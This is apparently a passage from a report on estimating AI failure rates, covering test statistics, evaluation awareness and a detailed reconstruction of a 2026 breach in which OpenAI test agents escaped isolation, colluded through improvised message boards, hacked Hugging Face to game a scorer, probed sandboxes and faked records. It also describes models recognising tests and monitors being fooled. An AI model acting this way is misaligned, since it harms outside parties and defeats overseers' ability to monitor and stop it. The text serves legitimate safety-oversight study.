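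The company would also need realistic failure rates for its safeguards. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR found that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The chance that a monitor misses an agent therefore depends heavily on whether it can read the agent's reasoning. One researcher's success is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but repeated exercises could provide one.

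Another requirement is to allow for safeguards that fail together. At Duane Arnold, the storm threw debris at the strainers for both generators, so the analysts assumed that about one in eight blockages would affect both. Had they treated the blockages as independent, a double failure would have looked much less likely. AI safeguards may be more closely linked. If a company uses copies of one model to do the work and to monitor it, a flaw that makes the agent misbehave might also make the monitor approve the misbehaviour.

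Analysts would also need a steady supply of reports. Fixed rules determine what nuclear plants must report, whether or not anyone thinks it important, but METR had to rely on what companies chose to publish or share. Researchers can collect some data directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes using a language model to score transcripts for agents that overstate how complete their work is or weaken people's oversight of it. This could show how often small failures occur, but not how likely each one was to lead to something worse.

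The first version could be as crude as the NRC's was, with a handful of starting events and one generic model for the whole industry. It would probably leave many incidents unscored, but a list of those would be useful because it would show where people do not yet understand how an accident could develop. Keeping the failure rates up to date would be harder than it is for a reactor. Diesel generators change slowly, so a failure rate from ten years ago is still informative, but AI companies replace their models every few months. They would have to measure the rates again each time, using tests that the new model might recognise as tests.

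## Can testing reveal failures that are rare or that a model hides?

A model that passes thousands of tests may still be unsafe, because a failure may be too rare to turn up or the model may recognise the tests and behave differently in them. Running more tests helps find rare failures, but it may not expose a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested.

### The rule of three

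Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and a tester draws n of those uses at random. Each test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so all n come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to know how high the failure rate could be without making a clean run surprising. By convention, the limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

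Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the model fails at most 1% of the time. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, it could still fail up to 30,000 times daily. The true number might be zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to tell. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the company would need 300 million tests without a failure, which is equal to three days of use.

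The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. In the earlier example of 1,000 test runs that shared folders in groups of 20, the company had closer to 50 independent tests, so the limit after a clean result would be 6% instead of 0.3%.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If engineers changed the software substantially after six years, they would have good reason to start counting again, because the earlier miles would have been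 driven by different software.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do. That would be weak evidence about deaths unless injuries and deaths had similar causes, the same problem that arose with Heinrich's triangle.

The rule of three uses only the test results. An engineer doesn't need millions of tests if they can show that a failure is physically impossible, for example because the agent has no connection to the network it would need to attack. That kind of argument is much harder to make about what a language model will write.

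### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A tester who records only passes and failures loses information about how likely the model was to fail. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 and comply once. A tester who sends the request once will probably record a pass, although the request is far riskier than one the model would comply with once in a billion attempts.

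*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for forecasting failures that have not yet happened. The method uses each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. Much of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. If testers can use a small test to predict how high these will get as the number of prompts grows, they can anticipate a failure before it happens.

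They found that the increase follows a regular pattern. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a tester who measures 1,000 prompts and forecasts the rest.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful reply | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1 billion | 9 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1 million | 6 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 | 2.7 |
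| 1 million (forecast) | about 1 in 60 | 1.8 |

In this example, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent in the last column by a third. No prompt in the measured sample was likely to cause a failure, but the forecast for a million prompts includes one that causes a failure about once in 60 attempts.

To fit the curve, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores in the sample. For each of these, they work out what share of the prompts score at least that high, and they fit a straight line through the logarithms of those shares:

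ln(share of prompts scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b

The worst score to expect among n prompts is the score that a share 1/n of prompts would match or exceed. If the logarithm of that share falls on a straight line against the score ψ, then ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where a is negative. Solving for the score gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, so the expected worst score rises linearly with the logarithm of n. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values of a random quantity approach one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel, produces a straight line.

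Researchers can measure a one-in-a-billion chance of a particular reply without sending the prompt a billion times. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, so they can multiply the probabilities of the words in the reply to get its exact probability. Jones and colleagues mostly used this method, applying it to specific harmful replies about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances.

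They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by a wide margin. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. An overestimate might delay a safe product, while an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

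These probabilities were for one exact wording, but a harmful reply can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether each reply contained the key information. Their forecasts of when the riskiest prompt would succeed on more than half of attempts were right 75% of the time.

They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model's standing instructions could lead it to choose power, self-preservation or copying itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the small sample had made the model prefer the bad option, the forecasts of the worst case were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. That is a modest advantage, and a model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to how it would act as an agent.

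The total risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful reply. If a million prompts each have a one in a million chance of producing one, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues can also forecast this total risk, which a developer would miss by looking only for prompts that are dangerous on their own.

It is unclear how far the line can be trusted. In the experiments, it was extended to deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the test, but going from 10,000 tests to 100 million uses is a 10,000-fold increase. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, whereas in actual deployment attackers change their methods when one fails and customers find new uses for a model.

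The method also needs the riskiest prompts in the sample to resemble the ones that will cause the failure. Smith and colleagues described a model that gives wrong answers only to users called Alice. In a sample without an Alice, the ten highest scores would reflect ordinary mistakes, and the line would give no information about the real problem. The forecast therefore works better for failures that get gradually more likely from one prompt to the next than for a failure with its own separate trigger.

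### Replaying real conversations

The other way to make a test more informative is to make it more like real use. In late 2025 OpenAI began publishing work on evaluations built from past conversations with its models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the full method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

In one study, researchers took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this use of their data, and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated auditor then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counted the known kinds to forecast how often they would occur after release. Once the model was released, the researchers made the same measurements on real conversations and compared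 the results with the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, a behaviour that nobody had written a test for. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and attributes it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the browser. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the period. They found that replaying old GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1 and auditing the results would have revealed it before release.

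Williams and colleagues ran this analysis afterwards, when they already knew what to look for, and they call it limited evidence, based on one fairly common behaviour. Still, it shows that the signs were present in replies to ordinary requests before any user had seen the model, so a developer could have learned of this failure without releasing the model.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across the models studied, the typical forecast of how often a model would misbehave was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, the forecast might have been 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

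OpenAI's older tests use prompts that previously caused trouble. In 13 cases, the replays and the older tests both covered a kind of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would go up or down in 12 of these cases, and the older tests in 7. The replays clearly did better, but developers learn which rates have changed that much only after release.

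The researchers also compared the replays with a simple forecast that nothing would change from the previous model. By the scoring rule they had chosen in advance, the replays beat this forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and were no better on average. The simple forecast was hard to beat because many rates had hardly moved. The replays did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate did change, which are the cases where a developer mainly needs a forecast.

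The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. At 100 million replies a day, a developer would have expected 1,700 cases a day but had 35,200.

To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A faithful replay should have produced the same rates as real use, but for the worst forecasts it did not. Most of the error therefore came from differences between the test system and the real one rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real system, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause.

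Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed, and running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to simulate those systems' responses, and gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and records of similar requests. A third model was then shown pairs of runs and asked which was real. At first it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all the extra material, its error rate rose to 49.5%, about what it would get by guessing. OpenAI used 120,000 runs from its staff's coding work to forecast, before deployment, that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories it tracked.

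Outside researchers can make similar but less accurate forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's private data. Outsiders can use it to check a company's forecasts for ordinary chat, but probably not for agents.

The rule of three also applies to replays. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a failure could happen almost 500 times a day and still be too rare for the method to measure. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

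Williams and colleagues suggest extending the method to rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for that selection. Suppose a failure happens only when one of the agent's tools breaks, which occurs in 1 conversation in 1,000. A tester who replays 10,000 conversations in which the tool broke without seeing the failure can put an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on its rate among them, and so 3 in 10 million overall. Getting the same bound from randomly chosen conversations would take 10 million replays.

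This works only if the tester knows where the failure is likely to occur. That knowledge could come from an analysis of the system, as Leveson would recommend, or from earlier failures. After incidents with an agent designed to work for long periods, OpenAI paused its use inside the company and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. OpenAI reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. That is encouraging because a model can improve on a test without improving anywhere else.

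### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, but models are now very good at telling the two apart. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as questions that read like an exam.

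A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. Claude Mythos 5.2, however, considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. That figure comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the underlying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

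Anthropic has looked for signs that its models know they are being tested but don't say so. It reports that test awareness in Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". For Mythos 5.2, a later model, investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity and judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. They found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites about 29% for an even earlier model.

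These percentages are easy to mistake for points on one rising line, but they measure different things.

| Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | A fresh copy, when asked, identifies a conventional test | 98.9–100% of transcripts |
| GPT-5.2 | Written reasoning shows awareness of an alignment test | 26.8% in tests for scheming |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The model privately considers that it may be in a test | About 29% of transcripts |
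| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Awareness of a test shapes a real choice | 43% of audit transcripts |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model considers whether it is under evaluation | 96% of runs in one AISI test |

*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found that several leading Chinese models can recognise safety tests, as American models can.

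Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but considers in 96% of them, AISI's figure, that it may be under evaluation. If it always behaves better when it has that thought, only the other 400 tests are evidence about ordinary use. By the rule of three, the limit on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 400. At 100 million uses a day, that is up to 750,000 failures instead of 30,000. Even this limit may be too low, because the 400 tests could differ from the rest in other ways. If the model had suspected every test, passing them would put no limit on its failure rate in ordinary use, however many tests the company ran.

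This is a worst case, because a model's reasoning can raise the possibility that it is in a test without changing what the model does. All 10,000 tests would then still count. The size of the problem depends on how much raising that possibility changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed.

Some evidence suggests that a model may behave better when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated at nearly the same rate with that statement (53%) as without it (57%). The result is tentative, because the experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. If it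 holds up, it is worrying, because a company that compared the two versions on an obvious test would greatly overestimate the improvement.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its results improved when the researchers told it the test's real purpose and got worse when they gave it a wrong one.

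A plausible explanation is that agents often guess the purpose of a test wrongly. An agent that thinks it is being tested for persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between their behaviour in tests and in real use. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is, so adding a safety margin cannot correct for it.

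Both findings fit *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), which had already reported in March that awareness of being in an evaluation had influenced the results of alignment tests. This awareness has since made it hard to tell whether a model is safer than the last one, because a better score could come from better training or from the model recognising the evaluation. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real software developer. Newer models behaved better when investigators examined the problem, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is correct, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

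Bad behaviour in a test is more reliable evidence than good behaviour. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that its justifications for this were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Developers who follow this advice will sometimes worry about a model that misbehaved only because it thought the situation was simulated, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

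Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues found that a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replays as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it mistook for tests. Replays therefore largely solve the problem of models recognising tests when the misbehaviour is common and occurs in ordinary chats.

Replaying real conversations helps less with the failures that people worry about most. In the Mythos Preview results that the Institute for Security and Technology cites, awareness of being tested was highest in tests of whether the model would resist shutdown, how it acted with a lot of autonomy, and what it did when it found unethical information. Few real conversations include such situations, so developers usually have to invent them, and an invented situation is easier to recognise as a test. A replay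 of someone's question about a spreadsheet would give a model planning a treacherous turn no reason to reveal itself, because it would have nothing to gain.

Developers can still measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. They could run the same task with and without an announcement, as peralice did, or compare tests with real use, as OpenAI has started to do routinely. A widening gap would be a useful early sign, before anything had gone badly wrong, that clean results were becoming less reliable. But comparing tests with real use requires records of how the model behaves once people rely on it, and those records won't include the rarest failures until they first happen.

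## What was visible before the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and broke in to get passing scores on tasks they could not solve.

In its technical report, OpenAI describes the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack that nobody had authorised. It is therefore a good test of whether a new kind of failure shows signs before it happens. There were several signs, and OpenAI's staff saw some of them.

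### Two months of signs

OpenAI intended most of its agents to work in isolation from one another, but this failed because the agents all had access to a shared service. The same assumption failed for the same reason in the earlier example of separate test runs.

| Date | What happened | Why it did not prevent the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file | Nobody was measuring this |
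| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents going online without permission | Staff did not understand the messages and did not act on the internet access |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to the agents and advise that the test need not stop | Staff partly understood the sign but did not act on it |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity causes an outage. Responders repair the service and tests resume | Staff acted, but did not understand the cause |
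| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover the breach | Staff acted too late |

An agent in a training run left the first note, asking for a file it needed but could not get. It guessed that an agent in another run might have the file. The next day, other agents began to find notes like this and leave their own.

OpenAI had not expected its agents to communicate through notes, but it had meant to keep them apart and could have checked whether it was succeeding. Monitoring the agents' written reasoning was a suitable way to check, and OpenAI already did this for some agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agent had written that it could communicate by uploading a note. The monitors covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not the tests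 that led to the breach. OpenAI does not say whether they covered the run in which the notes began. The notes seem to have been a known kind of warning sign, but OpenAI was not monitoring for it everywhere it needed to.

By late May the notes had grown into a message board. A team inside OpenAI saw an agent using it, and also saw agents going online without permission. OpenAI says it did not yet understand the wider implications. That is believable for the message board, because agents asking each other for files could easily look like a curiosity. It is less convincing for the internet access, because recognising that an agent has broken a rule does not require understanding the wider implications.

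The team also knew about the message board when the leaders who handled the July outage did not, much as TWA's pilots did not know about the United crew's near miss. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the team decided not to intervene or tell its superiors. OpenAI has confirmed only that those leaders were unaware, so the failure to tell them may have been an oversight.

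The alert on 27 June is the best evidence of a failure to act. After a security tool flagged suspicious activity, the on-call responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. But the responders advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain why. Perhaps suspicious activity seemed normal in a test of hacking, as foam strikes had come to seem normal at NASA. The responders may also have underestimated how far the agents had got. Agents had gained administrator control of the shared service on 26 June, but OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only on 5 July.

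By then the service had failed under the agents' heavy use. Responders took it offline, closed the security holes they knew about, and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

The responders had treated the problem as a fault in one piece of software, but it was also a problem with how the agents behaved. The main model behind the attack had been in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI believes that training reinforced the habit of communicating through improvised channels. If so, the model would have kept that habit even though rebuilding the service removed the old messages.

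OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. The alert on 19 July was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI connected that activity to the Hugging Face breach the next day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI therefore learned of the breach about a week late.

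In September the *New York Times* reported that two employees had also emailed executives months before the breach, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. According to the newspaper's summary, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The account comes from the employees and from messages the reporters saw. If it is accurate, the executives knew that proper monitoring was missing and chose not to add it.

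Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company largely agrees. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in its summary that they "should have".

None of these signs was clearly one that nobody had thought to look for, so the breach is weak evidence that people can learn indicators only from failures. It is also easy to judge the responders too harshly, because OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts they had seen that were false alarms. If there were hundreds, the decision on 27 June would be easier to understand, though still wrong.

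### What OpenAI found when it looked back

After the breach, OpenAI searched millions of records of its models' behaviour in training and tests. It found that two kinds of behaviour had worsened during a training run that helped produce the main model behind the attack.

One sign was probing, which included looking for hidden files or scoring code, inspecting system settings, and testing the limits of the tools provided. Agents did this especially when expected tools were missing or broken, and training sometimes rewarded it. One agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice website that gave it no way to set one. It took control of the underlying computer, changed the time, and received a positive reward.

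The other was unauthorised communication. Its overall rate stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data with each other, rose sharply. A developer who counted every case equally would have seen little change. As at Texas City, the useful measure was the rate of cases that could lead to something worse.

It is not clear how well either trend predicts an attack. OpenAI already knew what it was looking for, and it also found improvised communication in the training of some other models. Establishing a false-alarm rate would require including training runs whose models never attacked anyone. But both trends could have been measured during training, and a company does not need proof that probing leads to a breach before investigating why it is rewarding agents for taking over computers.

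OpenAI also found which tasks had driven the agents to cheat. Before the breach, none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to use the message board if they had more time to reason.

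OpenAI could have identified this hazard before the test by counting the tasks that no model had solved. ExploitGym's makers had said some of them might be impossible. The agent that wrote the first note in May had also been stuck, as had one that tried to get online four days earlier. OpenAI learned from the breach how much difference an impossible task could make when an agent had plenty of time and did not give up.

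### Whether monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI says that its "currently deployed" monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running in July. The company is not quite claiming that it already had adequate monitoring and failed to turn it on.

OpenAI made the statement on 26 August, eight days after publishing *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes a "new monitoring setup". Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine its reasoning and actions. Because the statement is about a system that OpenAI had changed since the breach, it does not show that the monitors of early July would have raised the alarm if OpenAI had extended them to ExploitGym.

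The claim may also depend on hindsight. For its look-back searches, OpenAI made its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the breach. It does not say whether the deployed system includes those improvements. If it does, OpenAI has in effect tested the system on the same breach it was adjusted to detect. The result would still be useful, because similar breaches may happen again, but it would be little evidence of whether the system could detect a new kind.

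A monitor without these improvements might also have worked, because the agents reasoned so openly. One wrote that it was attacking an outside company and that this was arguably unauthorised. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions but did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. So the claim is plausible, but OpenAI has not published enough to show that it holds without hindsight.

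A fairer test would be to run the monitors, exactly as they were in June, on the July records. OpenAI would need to report how many false alarms they raised as well as how early they caught the attack. False alarms could be a serious problem because ExploitGym asks agents to hack. If a monitor flagged 1% of 20,000 agents that were doing only what the test requires, the security team would get 200 false alarms and might start to ignore the monitor's alarms.

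OpenAI had much more than a day's warning. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the internal team had seen agents breaking the rules about six weeks before. Another alert would have helped only if the people who received it had been more ready to stop the test.

### New rules for stopping a run

OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they get an alert. The monitoring system is meant to notify them within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. For the most severe alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

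The new rule is a big improvement because it makes stopping the default, whereas on 27 June the test carried on because responders saw no need to stop it. The response should also be faster, with staff pausing such a test within about an hour of the monitor finding the problem. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and OpenAI's first steps to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the company's security monitoring tool.

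However, the rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June, because it only addresses whether an alert is false, and this one was not. The responders knew the agents were doing what the tool had detected, but mistakenly thought it did not matter.

OpenAI plans to list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents or test runs. With such a list, the team in late May would have had to report what it saw, whether or not it understood the messages. OpenAI also promises clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which matters because the restart on 7 July gave the agents a second chance.

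OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, use tools. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page. Until that exists, the system depends on people being willing to interrupt expensive work, which the executives in the *New York Times* account reportedly did not want.

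### METR's forecast and Cotra's surprises

In its May assessment of four AI companies, including OpenAI, METR forecast that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust "in the coming months". This gave OpenAI a general warning from outsiders in the same month that its agents started leaving notes.

The July breach broadly fits that forecast. Hundreds of agents worked together for days on something OpenAI had not permitted and did not know about. OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew they were running, so this was not a clear case of a rogue deployment. But the agents also ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, which is closer to what METR had in mind.

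The breach is a poor test of whether such a group could survive an investigation, because nobody at OpenAI was investigating the attack until 19 July. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the main family of models by 23 July, but it found one more version running on 29 July.

More worryingly, on 19 July, agents using a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. Stopping the original agents would not have removed this danger, because later agents could still use what they had left behind.

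METR's forecast was also hard to prove wrong, because it gave no probability and did not define what counted as a substantial increase. Many events would have seemed to confirm it.

In late July, after OpenAI had announced the breach, Cotra, who works at METR, listed five surprising things about it. The list is not a record of what METR predicted in May, but comparing it with the May assessment still shows which parts of the breach the assessment had prepared people for. METR had also flagged the risk of collusion, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary of its findings.

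| What surprised Cotra | Closest point in METR's May assessment |
|---|---|
| **Scale:** about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack | Small rogue deployments were plausible |
| **Messages:** agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week | Collusion was a risk |
| **Goals:** agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer, not to steal answers | Agents with hard tasks often cheated to look as if they had succeeded |
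| **Mutual help:** some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others | Collusion was a risk |
| **False records:** about 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands | Agents had sometimes tried to cover their tracks |

METR was most accurate about the agents' motive. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it, so they spent most of their effort making their answers look legitimate. According to OpenAI, its scorer did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

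The agents' motive shifted as they worked together. OpenAI found that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued access, information and passwords that might be useful to the group. They had started to gather these resources before they knew what they would need them for, so it is incomplete to describe them simply as cheating on a test.

The scale of the attack was much harder to foresee from earlier incidents, which mostly involved agents acting alone. An analyst who gave each agent an independent 1% chance of joining an attack would have expected about five of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack to join. According to Wijk and colleagues, over 90% did. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others persuaded agents that were running out of time to take part in risky experiments. A small minority of agents refused to join, calling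 the attack unethical.

METR's assessment gave OpenAI good reason to worry about unauthorised action by agents and some reason to worry about collusion, but it did not identify which measurement would matter most. A count of messages between supposedly separate agents would have been a better indicator than any score for how badly a single agent had behaved.

### What outsiders could check

Most information about the early signs comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues investigated the breach independently, but nearly all the data they studied came from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the events in training in May and June, OpenAI's safeguards, and the quality of its response. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. They therefore could not confirm who had seen the message board, why the test continued after 27 June, or whether the new monitoring would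 have caught the attack.

The reviewers took no payment from OpenAI and had more information than outsiders usually get. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and they spoke at length with nine researchers. But they had only six days on site, and many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long.

They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to get through this material. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule that out. They also could not be sure they had found every faked command in the transcripts. The fakes they noticed were small, obvious tests, and subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

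OpenAI could also remove non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report. It removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used, but they say that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions was missing.

METR had asked for considerably more after the breach became public. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a full investigation would let outsiders run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data for similar cases, which might take weeks or months. The investigators at OpenAI could not run the main model, and how its behaviour had arisen in training was out of scope. Yet the rises in probing and serious communication, probably the most useful early indicators in the case, come from training records that nobody outside OpenAI has independently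 checked.

Future access is uncertain too. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three members of its safety team in October. Two had worked on the investigation, including Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and did not link their dismissal to METR or the breach. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR.

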